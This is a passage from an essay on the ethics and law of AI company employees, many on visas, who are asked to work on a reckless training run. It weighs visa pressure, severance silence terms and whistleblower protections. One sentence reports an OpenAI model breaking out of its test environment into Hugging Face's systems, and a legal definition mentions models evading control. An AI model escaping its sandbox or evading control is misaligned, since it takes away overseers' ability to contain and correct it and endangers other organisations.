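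Recent graduates could face the same problem sooner. Many foreign students start their careers on Optional Practical Training, which lets them work for a limited time after an American degree. Fragomen lists a separate DHS proposal for fees of up to $100,000 connected with the program. If employers had to pay such a fee, a graduate who wanted to leave an AI company might find that only another AI company would hire her.

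### The state's rule and the employer's leverage

The government, not her employer, makes a visa holder leave the country when her job ends. The prospect of having to leave can still excuse her, but the government's role affects how much blame her employer deserves. Employers' groups have opposed the repeal because they want to recruit workers who have recently left other companies. Their opposition counts against the suspicion that technology companies want harsh rules so that their staff will obey.

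An employer can still use a rule it did not write to threaten a worker. Suppose a worker raises doubts about the run and her manager answers by asking how her green card is coming along. If he means that the company will drop her application unless she does the work, he is threatening her. She probably has no legal right to the company's sponsorship, but she took the job and waited for years partly because the company promised it. Losing it would therefore leave her worse off than both the predicted and the moral baseline. The threat is much weaker if USCIS approved her petition long enough ago, because she would keep her place in the queue even if the company withdrew the petition. Many workers may not know this, and a manager who lets one believe otherwise is deceiving her.

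The law requires a company that dismisses an H-1B worker to report it to the government, but the company usually chooses the date of the dismissal and can give her a month's notice or none. Suppose it offers to keep her on the payroll for two more months if she signs a nondisparagement term. Today that would give her about four months to find a new sponsor instead of two. If the grace period were abolished, it would give her two months instead of a day, and very few parents would refuse. Jeff Joseph of Manifest Law notes that the proposal leaves unclear whether a job has ended while a worker on paid leave still receives her salary, so she could not be certain that signing would give her the extra time.

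The extra two months are an offer because the company does not owe them to her. The company resembles the second factory owner in Zimmerman's example, who finds a man already stranded and offers him a bad job. It did not strand her, but it would be buying her silence cheaply because somebody else had. This would give her a fairly good excuse for signing and for keeping quiet about ordinary failings, but a worse one for concealing a danger to other people's lives.

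### What a move abroad takes away

A worker who has to leave the country may lose her friends, her husband's career, her son's school, and regular visits with a sister who lives nearby. Money does not replace these, so losing them is more serious than losing equity, even if the equity is worth more money.

Having to leave the country is more serious for some visa holders than for others. A Canadian engineer who moved to San Francisco last year can return to Toronto, a city she knows with a good market for her skills, and many citizens move further than that for a job. A Russian or Iranian researcher who has criticised her government may be in danger if she returns. Leaving is also harder for parents of a child born in the United States, because the child is normally a citizen and may stay, but a young child cannot stay without her parents.

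She also may not have to go home. Several AI companies have offices in London or Zurich, and other countries admit skilled researchers. If she still wants to work in AI, moving to London may be disappointing but not disastrous. But if she is leaving because she thinks the work is wrong, a transfer to the company's London office would do little to get her away from it.

People sometimes argue that visa holders accepted these constraints when they came, since they knew the visa was temporary. That is fair to someone who arrived last year, but less fair to a worker who arrived twelve years ago, joined the green card queue as soon as she could, and would have had permanent residence long ago if she had been born in Belgium. The rules have let her build a permanent life on a temporary visa, and she could not have foreseen at 25 that an employer would one day ask her to help with a reckless training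 run.

### Competing offers and none

Suppose Lin and Ravi both tell their manager that they will not work on the run, and the company dismisses them the same afternoon. Both have H-1Bs. Lin was born in China and is a senior researcher. Her husband works, their daughter is nine, and USCIS approved her green card petition two years ago. She has offers from two rival companies and from a bank that wants her to work on fraud detection. Ravi was born in India and finished his master's degree eighteen months ago. He shares a flat with two friends, the company had not begun a green card application for him, and he has no offers.

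Lin would lose far more by leaving the country, but she does not have to leave. The bank could file a petition within a couple of weeks, she would keep her place in the queue, and her daughter would stay at the same school. Her visa would therefore have been almost no excuse for going along with the run. The bank may pay her a third of what she earns now, but if that kept her from moving, she would be staying because of the money rather than her visa. Ending the grace period would not take this alternative away, though it would make her position more awkward because she would have to accept the bank's offer before speaking to her manager.

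Ravi probably has to leave. Sixty days is not long for someone with one job on his CV, and Ajay Jain Bhutoria, a former White House adviser who wants a grace period of 180 days, told PTI that interviews and visa paperwork often take months. Ravi would go back to India, where he has parents, friends and a reasonable chance of a software job. He would lose the career he had planned, and if he borrowed $80,000 for his degree, he would have to repay it from a much smaller salary. That is a real hardship, and most people would blame him less than Lin for doing the work. But he would not lose a home in the way Lin would, or a parent like Elena, who has a settled family and no other sponsor.

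Ravi's excuse also depends on whether he seriously looks for another job. If he had kept his doubts to himself and kept working on the run, he could have applied for other jobs in the evenings without his employer knowing. After six months and forty rejections, he could say with some justification that nobody else would hire him. He could not say so if he had applied only to other AI companies, or if he had turned down sponsorship from a hospital because it paid half as much.

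## Whether silence terms excuse keeping quiet, and what the law now protects

Once Ravi is back in India, his visa no longer explains what he does. He lost his job for refusing to work on the run, so he has not taken part in it. But suppose that on the day the company dismissed him, it offered him four months' salary, $60,000, for a promise never to criticise it, and he signed. If the run is as dangerous as he thinks and he tells nobody, his silence may be a different wrong, and he needs a separate excuse for it.

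### Taking part and keeping quiet

A worker usually signs a nondisparagement term when she leaves, after her work on the run is over, so the term cannot excuse her for having taken part. At most it excuses her for keeping quiet afterwards.

Keeping quiet about a dangerous training run is usually less wrong than working on it. A worker who prepares the data helps to cause the danger, while one who says nothing only fails to help others prevent it. But a company can often replace a worker on the run within weeks, and she may be the only person who can or will report what she saw. If three people saw a worrying test result and the other two have decided to say nothing, any warning has to come from her.

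Someone who signed can also say that she gave her word. This is a justification, since people ought to keep their promises, even ones they regret. But a promise to a company matters little compared with a serious danger to people who never agreed to bear it. Lawyers have a strict duty to keep their clients' secrets, yet the American Bar Association's model rules let them reveal those secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. The rule permits disclosure but does not require it, and hardly any forecast about an AI system is reasonably certain. Still, if even lawyers may break a client's confidence to save lives, a signed agreement is not enough to justify a worker's silence when she has good evidence that people could die.

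### Silence in return for severance pay

The company did not owe Ravi severance pay, so the $60,000 was an offer. He therefore has less of an excuse than the people who signed OpenAI's exit agreement to keep equity they had already earned, though his student debt counts for something. In both cases, the strength of the excuse depends on what the person keeps quiet about, and $60,000 excuses very little if people might die because of Ravi's silence.

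Breaking such a promise can cost more than the company paid for it. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed a nondisparagement term in her 2017 severance agreement. When she published a critical memoir in 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, took her to arbitration, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. Her agreement reportedly set damages of $50,000 for each breach. She still testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month. Ravi could offer to return his $60,000, but the company would not have to release him. He now faces a real loss if he speaks, so he has a better excuse for silence than when he signed, although he accepted that risk for money.

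Some agreements, like OpenAI's, also forbid workers to reveal that the agreement exists, so outsiders may mistake their silence for a lack of worries, and recruits cannot learn that the company pays departing workers to keep quiet. This secrecy would do little to excuse Ravi, because it would not make the money any harder to turn down, and he would be agreeing to mislead more people for the same amount.

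In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put nondisparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity and had been removing them since June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his own agreement had been very explicit that he could not discuss its existence or terms. Anthropic had since released him.

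McCandlish also promised that the company would not enforce the old terms against people who raised safety concerns. This did not cover other criticism, and a former employee might worry about who would decide what counted as safety. In October 2024 Anthropic made a broader promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for handling dangerous models. It promised that no nondisparagement clause it offered would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing the clause. Anthropic can rewrite the policy without asking the people who rely on it, so a cautious former employee might still want a signed release. Apart from that, an old Anthropic severance agreement is now a poor reason for keeping quiet about a danger.

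Other companies' terms are harder to find. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven leading developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Workers at the other six may not have known what protection their employer promised until they joined, or what it would ask them to sign until they left.

### What the law covers

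No single American law protects people who warn about AI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that laws for private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing and mostly do not cover warnings about AI safety. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues think it unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen this and told the government.

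Securities law deals with silence terms most directly. Rule 21F-17, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011, bars anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to SEC staff, for instance by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing staff to waive their right to whistleblower awards. The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI in 2024 also went to the SEC.

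A worker who thinks her company has deceived investors about its safety tests can write to the SEC no matter what she has signed. The SEC's rule does not help her if the company has told investors the truth about a reckless training run. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also bars listed companies from punishing staff who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public, and OpenAI's would gain it if it did the same.

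California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some dangers even when no law has been broken. Companies that develop the most powerful models may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic risk", or use contracts to stop them from reporting it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in the company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

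The act protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's manager, or a colleague with the same duties who has authority to investigate, but not reports to journalists. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities would qualify, but Laura, Tom and Elena, who prepare training data, probably would not.

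Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the act also leaves out contractors, consultants and outside auditors, and does not spell out back pay or compensation. Luskin thinks whistleblowers would have to show more than a good-faith belief in the danger. That seems too pessimistic, since the act requires only reasonable cause for the belief, but a company's lawyers could argue at length over whether an employee had reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties.

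Everyone else at a Californian company has to rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which covers all employees but applies only to breaches of the law. An employer may not punish a worker for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a breach, or for refusing to take part in an activity that would result in one. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a state appeal court held that an employee who refuses must show that the activity really would have broken the law. A worker who makes a reasonable mistake about the law is therefore protected if she reports her employer but not if she refuses the work.

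SB 53's framework requirement may help these workers more than its whistleblower chapter does. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and faces a penalty of up to $1 million for not following it. Suppose the framework requires the company to test whether a model helps with biological weapons before continuing a run. If managers skip the test, the company breaks state law, so any employee may report it under section 1102.5, and Elena could probably refuse to continue the run. If the framework requires no such test, skipping it is lawful and her manager may dismiss her for refusing. Because the company writes the framework, it largely decides which refusals the law protects.

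New York protects refusal much more broadly. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects workers who report, object to or refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is lawful. It also covers former employees and many contractors, and it counts a threat to report someone to the immigration authorities as retaliation. Workers must normally try to raise the matter with their employer before going to a public body. Two members of the same team, one in San Francisco and one in New York, could refuse the same task, and only the one in New York would have a claim.

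Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected reports of substantial and specific dangers as well as reports of illegal acts. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only exception among states whose laws mostly protect only reports of illegal acts, but Illinois is now another. The Illinois act still protects refusal only if the worker believes in good faith that taking part would break the law.

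| Rule | What a worker may report | Refusing a task | Criticising in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Possible breaches of securities law, to the SEC | Not covered | Not covered |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the act, if managing such risks is her job | Not covered | Not covered |
| California, section 1102.5 | Breaches of the law | Covered if the task would break the law | Not covered |
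| New York, section 740 | Breaches of the law and substantial, specific dangers | Covered for both | Not covered |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Breaches of the law and substantial, specific dangers | Covered if she believes the task would break the law | Not covered |
| Federal AI bill, not yet law | Breaches of federal law, neglected dangers and security lapses | Not covered | Not covered |

It is uncertain whether a training run counts as a "substantial and specific" danger, a phrase from the law that protects federal employees. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post in 2003 that staff shortages were making a busy road less safe, and her department dismissed her. In 2010 a federal appeal court held that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how bad it would be, and she got her job back the following year. Under that test,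 a worker who reports that managers ignored a dangerous result from a particular model has a fairly good case. A worker who reports that AI may kill everyone within ten years has a weaker one, because a court could find the danger too remote or too vague, however bad it would be. The law protected Chambers when she went to a newspaper because she worked for the government, but none of the laws in the table would protect a private company's employee who did the same.

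### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect workers nationwide. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let somebody steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or people inside the company who could deal with the problem. A worker who reasonably believed her report would be protected even if it turned out to be wrong.

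Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if she had no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights, so an exit agreement could not stop a former employee from writing to her senator. The bill also bans discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which would probably stop a company from excluding her from a tender offer for writing that letter. But it does not protect a worker who refuses a task or criticises the company in the press.

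The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

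In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure saves time, but a single lawmaker can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November.

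Congress had not settled the final defence bill by 1 December, so the amendment may still pass. If it fails, the sponsors will have to start again when a new Congress meets in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers. That need not hurt the proposal, since three of its six original sponsors are Democrats.

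Congress could also weaken the state rules. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House draft would replace the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. By December Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two authors, was reworking the resulting safety bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. General whistleblower laws such as New York's section 740 would probably survive either version, but workers who rely on SB 53 might lose its protections.

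### Whether protection weakens the excuse

If the law bars a company from punishing a worker for making a report, she has less to lose by making it, and her silence is harder to excuse. This argument is sound for the reports the law covers, but a ban on retaliation does not prevent many of the losses she could face.

The law's protection does nothing for a worker who resigns. If the researcher leaves at month 24 because the run is reckless, she forfeits $2 million in unvested units, however good her reasons and whichever state she lives in. If the company dismisses her for a protected report, she can sue, and a court might count the lost units as part of her damages. But she might wait years for the money, and a visa holder might have to leave the country long before then.

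Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. She denied the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues think that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that employees still at the company will learn from what happened to her.

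SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the few people it covers. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The federal bill would use a similar rule. But an objection to an ordinary product launch would probably not qualify as a report of catastrophic risk.

Legal protection therefore weakens the excuse for some kinds of silence but not others. A safety tester in San Francisco who knows that her company broke its own framework can hardly say she was afraid to tell the Attorney General, but she can still say she was afraid to tell the newspapers, because the company could lawfully dismiss her for it. Laws that protect reporting do little to weaken an excuse for taking part, except in New York, where a worker who reasonably believes the run is a substantial and specific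 danger may refuse to work on it. Elena would have less of an excuse there than in California, if she knew about the law and could bear the risk of relying on it.

### Whether everyone can at least report in confidence

A critic may answer that the researcher could write a confidential report in an evening, without resigning, suing anyone or talking to a journalist. The critic may add that a person who won't do that much for people she believes are in danger deserves little sympathy.

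The critic is right about the people SB 53 covers. A large developer must give them an anonymous way to report a catastrophic risk inside the company, update them monthly on its investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with directors whom a report accuses. Employees can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and the state does not have to release their reports under its public records law. The company must remind employees of these rights, so they cannot claim for long that they did not know about them. Federal trade-secret law also lets any worker show confidential documents, in confidence, to a lawyer or an official to report a suspected breach of the law.

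Reporting is riskier for a worker when few people could have written the report. If only three people saw the test result, her manager may guess that she complained, and he can make her job unpleasant without doing anything she could prove in court. This risk is a reason to consult a lawyer before reporting, write from home, and leave out details only she would know. It might excuse a delay of a few weeks, but hardly permanent silence about a danger to thousands of people.

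She may also doubt that a report would achieve anything. If the run is lawful, the Attorney General has no obvious power to stop it, and a $1 million penalty for breaking the company's own framework is less than the average OpenAI employee received in stock in 2025. But officials cannot ask for new powers against a danger nobody has told them about. From January 2027 the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized annual summary of the reports, and ten reports about skipped tests would be harder to ignore than one. A small chance of helping is enough to require her to spend an evening on a report, though not to give up her home.

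Someone outside California, or outside the narrow class of employees SB 53 protects, has fewer safe ways to warn anyone about a danger that breaks no law. She can write anonymously to an official, or tell her manager, who in most places could dismiss her for it. A former employee such as Ravi cannot be dismissed, and the company might never learn that he had written. He should also reread his agreement, because a promise not to criticise the company in public may not cover a private letter to a regulator.

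A researcher who reports her concerns confidentially has not kept quiet, but if she goes on preparing the training run, she still needs an excuse for that work. She could say that she is staying to find out whether the company acts on her report, and for a few weeks that may be a good reason. It is no longer a good reason if the company keeps telling her in monthly updates that it is still looking into the report, and her team has already started training the next model.
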